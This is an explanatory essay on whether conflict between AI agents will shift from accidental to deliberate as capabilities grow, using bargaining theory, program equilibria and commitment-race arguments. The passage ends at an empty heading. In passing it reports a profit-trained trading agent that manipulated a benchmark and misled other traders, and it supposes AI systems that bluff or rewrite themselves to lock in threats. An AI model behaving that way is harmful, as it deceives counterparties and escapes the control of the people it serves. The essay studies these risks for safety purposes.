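# Whether AI conflict risk shifts from error-driven to calculated as capabilities grow

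## Two ways AI systems could come into conflict

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, often for people or firms whose interests differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of agents already do work ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. When such agents interact, they can leave all of their owners worse off. This will sometimes result from a mistake and sometimes from a risk that an agent took on purpose. Which cause will matter more as the systems grow more capable is an open question.

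Two invented cases show the difference. Suppose two trading agents each have a large holding of the same bond to sell by evening. Both owners do best if the agents sell slowly, because heavy selling drives the price down. One agent sends a burst of small test orders. The other mistakes them for the start of a rush to sell and speeds up, hoping to finish before the price falls. The first agent sees the faster selling, draws the same conclusion and speeds up too. Ten minutes later both have sold everything, far below the morning's price. Each sped up because it thought the other had already started a rush, not because it had weighed the risk of a price collapse and accepted it.

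Now suppose two agents are negotiating for two firms over a joint venture that would earn 100 million dollars. Each can lodge a deposit that its firm forfeits if it accepts less than 70 million, and the deposit is so large that the firm would rather lose the venture than forfeit it. Each agent lodges one before learning whether the other has. The demands add up to 140 million, so the venture never starts and both firms get nothing. Here, though, each agent knew that the other might bind itself too, and went ahead because the likely gain seemed worth the risk.

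### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

Conflict, defined broadly enough to cover both error and calculation, is an outcome of a dispute that is worse for every party than some other outcome available to them. Economists call such an outcome inefficient. Clifton's 2022 post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines costly conflict this way (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). Hammond and colleagues count any outcome off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, as conflict if the agents' goals only partly overlap. Wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared fishery all qualify as conflict.

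Clifton concedes that this broad definition does not single out the especially bad cases. It covers both a negotiation that wastes an afternoon and a war, so the number of conflicts could fall without the damage falling.

Failures between agents that share the same goal fall outside the definition of conflict. Hammond and colleagues call these failures miscoordination. In one example, they trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This was not a conflict, because blocking the vehicle served neither model's goal.

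Deliberate conflict over a dispute is hard to explain because it is inefficient. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, raised this problem for states. Both sides lose something in a war, and both know this beforehand, so the puzzle is why they don't agree in advance to roughly the settlement the war would have produced and keep what it would have destroyed.

To illustrate his model, suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the fighting, whoever wins.

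- A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting.
- B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

A does better than fighting with any share above 50. B does better with any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting, and this interval is the bargaining range. In general, if the prize is 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the two sides' costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 20, which A and B keep by not fighting and can divide between them. The range still exists when one side is much stronger. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves up to 80–100, and B has to settle for much less.

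The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon thinks are fairly weak. First, there must be one true probability of victory, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. Second, the parties must not be risk-seeking, meaning that they like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Third, the prize must be divisible. A throne or a holy site seems hard to divide, but side payments or a lottery can make up for that. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars between families.

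An agent could also prefer a fight to every possible settlement, out of pure spite or because it would rather punish a rival forever than accept less than its demand. The fight would then be efficient, since no other outcome would be better for everyone. Clifton considers these extremes unlikely. Milder spite is a more realistic worry, since it makes an agent less averse to fighting and so narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to a fight.

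Clifton's account of conflict between AGIs builds on Fearon's bargaining model of war, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to a war between AI systems and people. In both, the parties may fail to reach a deal that is better for them than fighting if they hide what they know about their own strength or commit themselves to incompatible demands.

### Mistakes and gambles

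A conflict is error-driven if no party chose to risk it. Such conflicts come from misreading, malfunction, inconsistency or poor reasoning, as in the bond sale. A conflict is calculated if at least one party knowingly accepted the risk because the expected gain seemed worth it. Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish the failures of agents that competently pursue their objectives from those caused by incompetence or vulnerability.

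A conflict can be calculated even if no one wanted it. Historians have long distinguished wanted wars from unwanted ones. Fearon argues that even a war that looked like a good bet leaves both sides worse off than the same settlement would have without the fighting. He is objecting to the view, held by many scholars, that wanted wars are efficient because leaders would not have chosen war if some settlement had suited both sides better. In the joint venture, the agents wanted 70 million and risked the collapse to get it.

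A conflict counts as calculated if at least one side knowingly gambled on it. In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders refused to compromise because they believed that Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it struck immediately, and Japan attacked. The war was calculated despite Russia's mistake, because Japan knew the risk it was taking.

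A conflict is calculated if a party saw the risk and took it, even if it estimated the odds poorly. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7. After the costs of fighting, A expects 50 and B expects 60, and no split of 100 gives both what they expect. If the two have the same information, at least one of them has reasoned badly. Fearon calls this bounded rationality, a limited ability to cope with a complicated problem. Both would still know that fighting was a gamble, so the conflict would be calculated. This matters for any forecast, because better reasoning could then reduce some calculated conflicts as well as accidental ones.

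Conflict from incompatible commitments is hard to classify because it can look like a mistake even when both agents chose well. For example, two agents might each commit to demanding 70 out of 100, although either could get 30 by giving way. Clifton points out that an agent has to choose its commitments without knowing the other's, and that a narrow set of demands can be the best choice for each agent even if the two sets turn out to be incompatible.

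Adding numbers to the joint venture example shows how. Suppose two flexible agents split the money 50–50, and a flexible agent accepts 30 from one that has bound itself to 70. If both have bound themselves, both get nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the other agent stays flexible. An agent that binds itself gets 70*q* on average, and one that stays flexible gets 50*q* + 30(1 − *q*), so binding is better whenever *q* is above 0.6. If exactly 40 percent of agents in a population bind themselves, and every agent knows this, both choices bring 42 on average. No agent is making a mistake, but 16 percent of meetings (0.4 × 0.4) still end with both sides getting nothing.

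Erik Gartzke makes a related point about human wars in *War Is in the Error Term*. He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, that the onset of war is partly random, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A bad outcome does not show that the decision behind it was a mistake, so incompatible commitments count as calculated conflict whenever at least one party knew that the demands might clash. If neither agent had considered that the other might also commit itself, the conflict would be error-driven. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator would need evidence of what the agents expected when they acted, because the outcome would be the same in both.

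### What "capability" bundles together

How either kind of conflict changes as AI systems become more capable depends on which of their abilities improve. At least five abilities are relevant.

- Reliability is getting a task right every time and not just most of the time. An unreliable agent can start a conflict through a slip that it would not repeat on a second attempt.
- Modelling of others is the ability to predict what another agent believes, wants and will do. It would have prevented the bond sale. It also helps an agent to judge how hard it can press a rival.
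- Power to harm sets the stakes. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an agent that hacks another system to limit its resources. Without some such power a threat is empty, and most mistakes are cheap.
- Power to commit means being able to bind oneself to a course of action so that going back is impossible or costly. It can hold a peace agreement together or lock in a demand, and Clifton warns that more of it could increase the danger from incompatible commitments.
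- Power to verify is the ability to check what another agent intends and what it has bound itself to do. In Clifton's example, AGIs let their counterparts inspect copies of them.

An AI system's power and its strategic reasoning need not grow together. Goldstein treats them as separate features of the systems he worries about, and Clifton suggests that early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine an opponent's inner workings. Measuring capability on a single scale hides such gaps. A system could be strong enough to make a serious threat but still unreliable enough to misread the reply. A mixed regime is the range of capability in which systems can make serious threats but still make serious mistakes.

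Goldstein is also interested in a "middle" range of AI capability, but he defines it by AI's power relative to humanity's. Systems much weaker than humanity would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. Two AI systems could be evenly matched at any point on that scale, and could be either reliable or unreliable.

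### Four forecasts, and the difference between a crossover and a peak

The optimistic forecast is that conflict fades as AI systems grow more capable, because capable agents find a deal that is better than fighting and make sure it is kept. A more pessimistic forecast is that conflict becomes deliberate, because agents stop making mistakes but still take risks that benefit them. Accidents may also persist however capable the systems become. Or the danger may be greatest at intermediate levels of capability, when agents can already make threats but still make mistakes.

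In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues come close to predicting deliberate conflict. They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but add that greater capability may make matters worse when the agents' goals themselves conflict with a good outcome. But they distinguish agents that share a goal from agents that do not, rather than accidental from deliberate conflict, and agents with different goals can also fight by accident. The full forecast, that error-driven conflict will decline and calculated conflict will overtake it, is an inference from claims made by different authors.

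The crossover, the capability level at which calculated conflict overtakes error-driven conflict, is easy to confuse with the peak, the level at which total conflict risk is highest. If accidents fall steeply while deliberate risk-taking rises slowly, total risk declines all the way to the crossover, and the world is safer there than it was before, even though half of the remaining risk is deliberate. If deliberate risk-taking keeps rising faster than accidents decline, the peak comes after the crossover. Risk could also peak without a crossover if more powerful systems make each accident more damaging until reliability improves enough to offset this, and calculated conflict never becomes the larger share.

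## The view that capable systems will avoid costly conflict

On the optimistic forecast, AI systems come into conflict mainly because they are not yet very competent. Better systems would misread each other less often. They would also have less reason to gamble on a fight, because they could find a settlement that suits both sides and ensure that both keep to it. The claim about mistakes is easier to defend than the claim about gambles, which rests on game theory about agents that can read each other's code.

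### Fewer mistakes

Hammond and colleagues expect less miscoordination from better AI systems because agents with the same goal can coordinate if they can talk. One agent can announce what it will do and the rest can adapt, and none of them gains by lying or ignoring the announcement. In the driving experiment, a single message about which way to pull over would have been enough, provided there was time to send it. Hammond and colleagues expect trouble to remain where decisions must be made in a split second or communication takes too many resources.

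They are more guarded about agents with different goals. They warn that AI systems in military command could cause rapid escalation, but add in a footnote that "suitably robust" systems could make fewer of the errors of judgement that worsen human conflicts. Such systems could take in a lot of information quickly, consider many outcomes and give calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty, so that events they rate as 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. In the bond sale, such an agent might have recognised that the burst of small orders was probably a test, and waited.

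AI systems could also help settle other parties' disputes by searching a wider range of possible deals, monitoring agreements or mediating. But Hammond and colleagues compare these systems to adults, who can stop children from fighting yet still fight each other.

### What software agents could do that people cannot

Good judgement alone does not get rid of calculated conflict. An agent that reasons perfectly may still find a fight worth risking if it cannot tell how strong its rival is or cannot rely on the rival's promises. Clifton sees reason for optimism here because AGIs "may be much better at credible commitment and disclosure of private information".

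An AGI could copy itself and let its counterpart examine the copy until the counterpart is satisfied that it knows which commitments the AGI has made, whereas a government cannot give a rival a copy of its cabinet to question.

Two AGIs could also jointly build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". This would help enforce promises that a party will later want to break. Suppose A expects B to become much stronger and is tempted to attack while it still can. B would gladly promise to compensate A for its weaker position, but nothing would make B keep the promise once it is strong. If both have already handed their forces to a successor built to carry out the treaty, B can no longer go back on it. A successor could also enforce a lottery to settle a dispute over a holy site, since the loser would otherwise have no reason to accept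 the result.

Finally, copies of the two AGIs could inspect each other in full and report back only what the bargain requires, so that each AGI could prove its strength without revealing its vulnerabilities.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have worked out what agents with such abilities could achieve by studying program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and credit Tennenholtz with developing it formally.

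*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that one gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each programmer does better by refusing, whether the other shares (5 rather than 3) or refuses (1 rather than 0), so both refuse and get 1.

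Now let them submit programs. One possible program shares if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise refuses.

- If both programmers submit it, the texts match, both programs share, and each programmer gets 3.
- If one of them submits anything else, the texts differ and the other's program refuses. The one who switched gets 1 at best.

Neither programmer can gain by switching programs alone, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium. The programmers don't have to trust each other or expect to meet again. The reasoning isn't circular either, because each program compares the text of the two programs and doesn't have to predict a move that depends on its own.

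The proof assumes a single round, a programming language that both players know, and programs without loops, so every program finishes. It also assumes that each program can read the other's actual code and that this code determines the move. Under the same assumptions, Tennenholtz proves a general result for any number of players. Any outcome they could produce by choosing their moves independently, at random or otherwise, can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure with all the others trying to minimize its payoff. The programs punish anyone who submits a different text.

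Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle". Two programs that behave identically but differ by one comma will refuse to cooperate with each other. The paper studies programs that run their opponents' code instead of comparing texts. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, build on one such program, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program does when playing against it. If that probability is 1 percent, two such programs simulate each other in a chain of about 100 steps on average, until one step cooperates outright and the cooperation passes back up the chain. In the disk-space game, a programmer whose program always refuses would get 5 one time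 in a hundred and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.04, far less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

### Commitments that depend on commitments

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) extends the idea from programs to anything that binds a player, such as a contract, an advertisement or a lawyer. In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards anyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they get a cooperative settlement.

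The flexible lawyer responds to the type of lawyer on the other side, not to what that lawyer does. If both lawyers' commitments depended on what the other does, the commitments could contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price 50 dollars below the other's, which no pair of prices can satisfy.

They also show how commitments can settle a dispute over something that cannot be shared. Suppose each of two players can fight for a prize or give it up. If both fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gives way gives each player 5 on average. If the players randomise separately and are equally likely to fight, they do best by each fighting with probability 5/8. That gives each only 3.125 on average, because sometimes both fight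 and sometimes both give way.

The players can create the coin toss themselves. Each seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, and a binding contract gives the prize to the first player if the numbers match and to the second if they don't. A player who picks at random has an even chance whatever the other writes, so neither can rig the result.

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any finite two-player game there is a set of commitment devices that can make any outcome an equilibrium, including every efficient one, provided that each player gets at least what the other cannot prevent it from getting. Each player may also play the game without committing. A rich enough set of voluntary devices, they write, "is enough to resolve all such conflicts", meaning those in which self-interest leads away from a cooperative outcome. This result is close to the optimistic forecast, but the proof assumes that each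 player knows exactly what the other stands to gain and lose, and that each device can read the other correctly. Kalai and colleagues describe the devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

### Bargaining with secrets

Real rivals rarely know each other's strength. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) allows for this uncertainty, but its result covers only outcomes in which no player would gain by pretending to be stronger or weaker than they are. DiGiovanni and Clifton remove this restriction by letting players reveal their private information only if the other side has committed itself in a particular way.

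Their main example is a war between two countries over territory. With numbers added, the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. Country 1 makes an offer, and country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Country 2's army is either weak, with a 30 percent chance of winning, or strong, with a 60 percent chance, and country 1 thinks the two are equally likely. After costs, a weak country 2 expects 20 from war and a strong one expects 50.

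If country 1 offers 50, country 2 accepts whether it is weak or strong, and country 1 keeps 50. If country 1 offers 20, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 80, but a strong country 2 goes to war, which leaves country 1 with 30. The two cases are equally likely, so the low offer gives country 1 an average of 55. Country 1 therefore offers 20 and accepts an even chance of a calculated conflict in which neither side has made a mistake.

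A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength. If it had nothing else to hide, it would invite inspectors, and any country that turned them away would show that it was weak. But suppose inspectors who assess the army also learn the location of a weak point, which country 1 could then attack. After the inspection, a strong country 2 would get an offer of 50 and then suffer the attack, which is worse than the 50 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

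With conditional disclosure, country 2 reveals everything only if country 1 has committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering a share equal to country 2's real chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 60 instead of 50, and country 1 gets 40 instead of 30. Forges's result does not cover this deal, because without verification a weak country 2 would claim to be strong. Here the disclosure is verifiable, so a weak country 2 can't pretend to be strong.

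DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such devices, any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if each player, given what it knows, expects to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it. They assume that the players start with the same probabilities about each other's secrets, that nobody can fake a disclosure, that everyone trusts a common source of random numbers, and that commitments are binding and readable by the other side. To show how AI agents might meet these conditions, they describe a secure box in which copies of the agents read each other's code. The copies report only what the commitments allow, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

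DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on how well such agents could cooperate. They say that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency it requires, and that neural networks trained by different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. Some obstacles could remain however much verification improves. Clifton imagines vast AGI civilisations whose willingness to fight depends on so many factors that a rival could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations.

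### Why a peaceful equilibrium might not be reached

None of these authors concludes that capable systems will be peaceful. Clifton states the reasons for optimism most directly, but he does so while arguing that capabilities are not enough to prevent costly conflict. Besides the computational limits, he points out that designing more transparent successors might take so long that an agent falls behind its rivals, and that early systems may lack the skill to do it. He adds that incompatible commitments would remain a problem however good agents became at commitment and disclosure. Agents could therefore miss an efficient equilibrium even if one exists.

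The theorems allow for bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the disk-space game, two programs that always refuse are also an equilibrium, because neither programmer can get more than 1 by switching alone. Clifton thinks agents that can coordinate on an equilibrium are unlikely to settle on an inefficient one. That seems right in this game, since both programmers prefer the same alternative. Xiong claims in a preliminary paper, *Commitment Design* (2018), that a suitably designed commitment protocol can always achieve efficiency, but rivals would still need to agree on the protocol.

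Choosing between several good equilibria is harder if the parties rank them differently. Kalai and colleagues concede that their equilibria require "a high degree of coordination". They picture a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think talking first would probably solve this, as it usually does in real life. But the buyer wants a contract with a low price and the seller wants a high one. Announcing a choice is enough when agents share a goal, but here each side can answer the other's demand with its own. The same problem affects programs that check for a matching text. If each specifies a split that favours its own side, the texts differ and both programs carry out the punishment.

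DiGiovanni (2026) builds a model around this difficulty in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. In the first phase, each can commit to constraints on how it will bargain, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. This phase ends once each knows which bargaining program the other has committed to. In the second phase, the programs exchange demands and state what they will do if bargaining fails. The agents split the resource if the demands are compatible; otherwise, each does what its program prescribes, which may be to fight.

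Several of the model's assumptions favor the optimists. All commitments are fully credible, and there is no private information about strength or resolve. A program's demands can also depend on what can be proved about the other program. For example, Alice's might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. But DiGiovanni drops the usual assumption that the agents commit simultaneously, and the assumption that their beliefs about each other's commitments are accurate enough to put them in equilibrium.

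The case for dropping that second assumption rests on the order of events. An equilibrium requires each agent's choice to be the best reply to what the other does, but in the first phase each agent has to choose commitments before it knows all of the other's. Alice may even have a reason to stay ignorant. If Bob would make a high demand only because he expected it to sway her, she can close her channel until she can commit to a program. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might do the same, and both could then make commitments without knowing the other's.

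So the theorems identify outcomes that would be stable if the agents reached them. Predicting whether they will requires knowing what each agent believes about the other and when each makes a binding commitment. DiGiovanni leaves the full argument against assuming equilibrium to later work. One follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, calls some common ways of framing bargaining problems confused and proposes mechanistic explanations of how bargaining fails.

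The model does not show that conflict is likely, and greater capability could still reduce it. An agent that predicts others well will get into fewer conflicts by mistake. But bad luck can still lead to conflict even when beliefs are perfectly calibrated, as in the joint venture. Alice could also use better predictions to find opponents who will give in to an extreme demand.

An optimist can answer that capable agents would plan for clashes. Clifton suggests commitments with a fallback, under which two agents whose demands turn out to be incompatible try another round of bargaining before they fight. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) have the most hopeful result of this kind. According to the summary *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, they show that if agents can see well enough into each other's workings, each has its own reason to avoid the worst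 breakdowns in bargaining. The researchers construct strategies that, if every agent adopts them, guarantee each agent at least the trade it likes least, which is still better than no trade.

These strategies are safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as without them. The guarantee holds only if everyone adopts the strategies, and the summary calls the incentive to adopt them plausible, not certain. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule out such improvements, or weaken the other side's incentive to agree to them.

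## The view that capable systems will risk conflict on purpose

An agent that reasons well can still end up in a fight because it chose to risk one. If an aggressive demand succeeds often enough, it makes sense to make it, even though it will sometimes fail and lead to conflict. The more pessimistic forecast is that better AI systems will spot more of these gambles and judge them more accurately.

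Hammond and colleagues come closest to this forecast in a footnote contrasting miscoordination with conflict. Agents with different goals can fail even when each pursues its own goal competently, so greater capability may make the outcome worse.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This would serve the user well, but if enough people had such an assistant, the restaurants would fill up with bookings that nobody meant to keep. Most people don't do this today because it would take them hours.

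Clifton argues that capability is not enough to prevent costly conflict, but this does not imply that more capable agents will have more conflicts. Whether they do depends on how greater capability affects each cause of deliberate conflict.

### Gambling on what a rival will accept

In the earlier example, A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and lose 10 from the fighting, so it expects 50. Now suppose that B would lose either 10 or 30 from the fighting, and only B knows which. B expects 30 from a fight in the first case and 10 in the second. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

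- If A demands 70, B accepts whatever its cost, because the remaining 30 is at least as good as fighting. A gets 70 for certain.
- If A demands 90, B accepts only if its cost is 30. Let *h* be the chance of that. A gets 90 with probability *h* and 50 otherwise, which averages 50 + 40*h*.

The higher demand is better for A whenever *h* is above 0.5, and it leads to a fight with probability 1 − *h*. Both sides reason correctly, but if *h* is 0.6, A accepts a 40 percent chance of a fight because it expects 74 from the higher demand instead of 70 from the lower one.

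Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not solve such bargaining failures by default, because the failures come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability. An optimist can reply that a more capable A would find out how much B would lose in a fight. If A knew this for certain, it would demand 70 or 90 accordingly, and B would always accept.

But a partial improvement in A's knowledge can make a fight more likely. Suppose *h* is 0.4, so that A plays safe, demands 70 and never fights. Then A gets better at reading B. Half the time it now sees signs that raise *h* to 0.7, and half the time signs that lower *h* to 0.1. When *h* is 0.7, A demands 90 and runs a 30 percent chance of a fight. The overall chance of a fight rises from zero to 15 percent, even though A's beliefs are more accurate. A is also better off, averaging 74 instead of 70. The risk disappears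 again only as A's reading of B approaches certainty. Clifton similarly warns that a small improvement in disclosure could make this kind of conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would eliminate it.

B could also volunteer the information, but it has a reason to do so only if A will let it keep part of what they save by not fighting. In the "unravelling" argument of the economists Grossman and Milgrom, the toughest parties prove how tough they are, which makes everyone who stays silent look weaker. The next-toughest then have a reason to do the same, and so on. In this example, though, a B whose cost of fighting is 10 gains nothing by proving it, because A would demand 70 and leave B with 30, which is what B expects from fighting.

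A B with a cost of 30 would like to pass for a tougher one, because it would then get 30 instead of 10. AI systems may get better at bluffing as they get better at reading others. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent that was trained only to maximise profit and learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the state of the market. Goldstein adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that people cannot interpret the systems' inner workings. But he is writing about war between AI and humanity, and two AI systems might have better ways to inspect each other, including the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose.

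Spite also affects how readily an agent gambles. Clifton points out that if developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain an advantage by giving up some of its own points to make a rival lose more. Evolutionary game theorists have explained spite in a similar way. The spite would come from the training environment, so developers could in principle remove it without making the agent less capable.

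Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow continually, sometimes in sudden jumps, which may also increase the temptation to attack a rival before it grows stronger. Binding promises of peace would remove that motive, but the ability to make them would also let agents commit to demands.

### Racing to commit

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains how a negotiator can gain by giving up some freedom of choice. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

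Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could end up racing to make irrevocable commitments. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about, even if someone created it maliciously. Such agents are bullies who threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards who give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. An agent that commits first can therefore make the other give in, so each wants to commit as early as possible. Being first depends on what each agent knows more than on the clock, since an agent is too late if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own.

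In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

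The two standards sound alike but can give very different results. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 hours of computing time. The first could use all of it, the second could use at most 50 hours, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives each agent 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 hours and the second about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of what it could use. If the first agent insists on 67 hours and the second on 50, each thinks the other is bullying it.

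Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that no capable agent would be so stupid. He replies that the race gives each agent a reason to commit before it has finished thinking, even though all of them would be better off learning more first. They may therefore be less wise when they commit than they later become. His reply makes the race an awkward example of calculated conflict. The agents choose to hurry, but the clash could come from something neither had considered, such as the existence of a second standard of fairness. In that case the conflict is error-driven, and the agents' strategic skill has helped to cause the error.

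Kokotajlo calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. Another objection is that an AGI that fell for this argument for acting before it is too late would also fall for many sillier ones, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it.

Bob could try to avoid a clash by learning Alice's commitments before making his own. But DiGiovanni explains that if Alice expects that Bob would look at her commitments only to adapt to her demands, she has a reason to demand more from anyone who has looked. Bob then has to choose between a worse deal and a risk of conflict, and he may prefer the risk. DiGiovanni concludes that capable agents have no guaranteed way to make their demands compatible, but not that conflict is inevitable.

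AI systems could make much firmer commitments than people can. Kokotajlo observes that an AGI could alter its own code to commit itself to punishing an offence forever. Hammond and colleagues point out that some threats are credible only if no human can stop them, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders.

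The joint venture example can show whether firmer commitments mean more conflict. An agent benefits from binding itself to 70 million only if the chance that the other agent is bound is below 40 percent. If both bind themselves with a probability of exactly 40 percent, 16 percent of negotiations fail. Now suppose that an attempt to commit holds only with probability *r*, and that an agent whose attempt fails stays flexible.

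- If *r* is below 0.4, the other agent's chance of being committed is always below 40 percent, so both agents always try. The demands clash with probability *r*², which is 1 percent when *r* is 0.1 and 9 percent when *r* is 0.3.
- If *r* is above 0.4, committing would stop paying if both agents always tried. In the symmetric equilibrium, each tries just often enough to keep its chance of being committed at 40 percent. Clashes stay at 16 percent however reliable commitments become.

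Better commitment technology therefore makes this kind of conflict more common, but only up to a point. Above 0.4 there are also equilibria without clashes, in which one agent always tries to commit and the other never does. Neither would gain by switching alone, but each would rather be the one that commits. Below 0.4 these peaceful equilibria do not exist, because an agent always does better by trying to commit.

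Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reach a bleaker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. Their negotiators choose how much to demand and pay a small cost to commit. If commitments are certain to hold, either one side takes everything or there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts to commit can fail, only one outcome remains once the players rule out every strategy that is bound to do worse than another. In that outcome, conflict has probability *r*², where *r* is the probability that a commitment holds. This is true even when *r* is high, so commitments that hold 90 percent of the time would produce conflict in 81 percent of negotiations.

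The 16 percent ceiling can disappear, for example if the demand in the joint venture rises from 70 to 100. A flexible agent would then get nothing from a committed one, so it has no reason to stay flexible. Trying to commit is better as long as the other agent's attempt might fail.

These results depend on the rules of the negotiation. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes the 2008 result as applying to commitments that parties can attempt only before negotiations start. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, let commitments wear off over time. The two sides still start with incompatible demands but reach agreement once one side's commitment lapses, so the result is delay rather than complete breakdown. Voting rules also matter when there are more than two parties. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, an inefficient equilibrium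 always exists if everyone has to agree, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule.

People with the power to commit have made much more moderate demands than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided 12 euros. One person proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding commitment to reject anything below a chosen amount. Theory predicts that selfish responders would demand 10 euros, but most asked for about half or slightly more. In another version, both people could commit at the same time, and both tended to commit to an equal split. In the later rounds, pairs in both versions lost almost no money, while people without the power to commit continued to lose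 money through rejected offers.

This result is encouraging, but it may reflect how people behave more than how commitment works. Chlaß and Miettinen find that their results are consistent with people wanting to return kindness and caring that both sides have equal opportunities. The equal split was also obvious to everyone, unlike the division of computing time in the earlier example. AI agents might learn similar norms from human data, or competition might lead to those norms being removed in training.

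Very similar agents have another reason for restraint. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, each might reason that the other will make the same choice, so committing would bring it nothing and staying flexible would bring it 50 million. Hammond and colleagues discuss this kind of reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. DiGiovanni doubts that it will always prevent a clash, because two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still see the problem differently or have different evidence. Agents might also use conditional commitments or agree on a fallback in case their demands clash, but they would have to do so before making incompatible commitments. Clifton counts such clashes as miscoordination, whereas Hammond and colleagues use that word only for agents that share a goal.

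### Extortion

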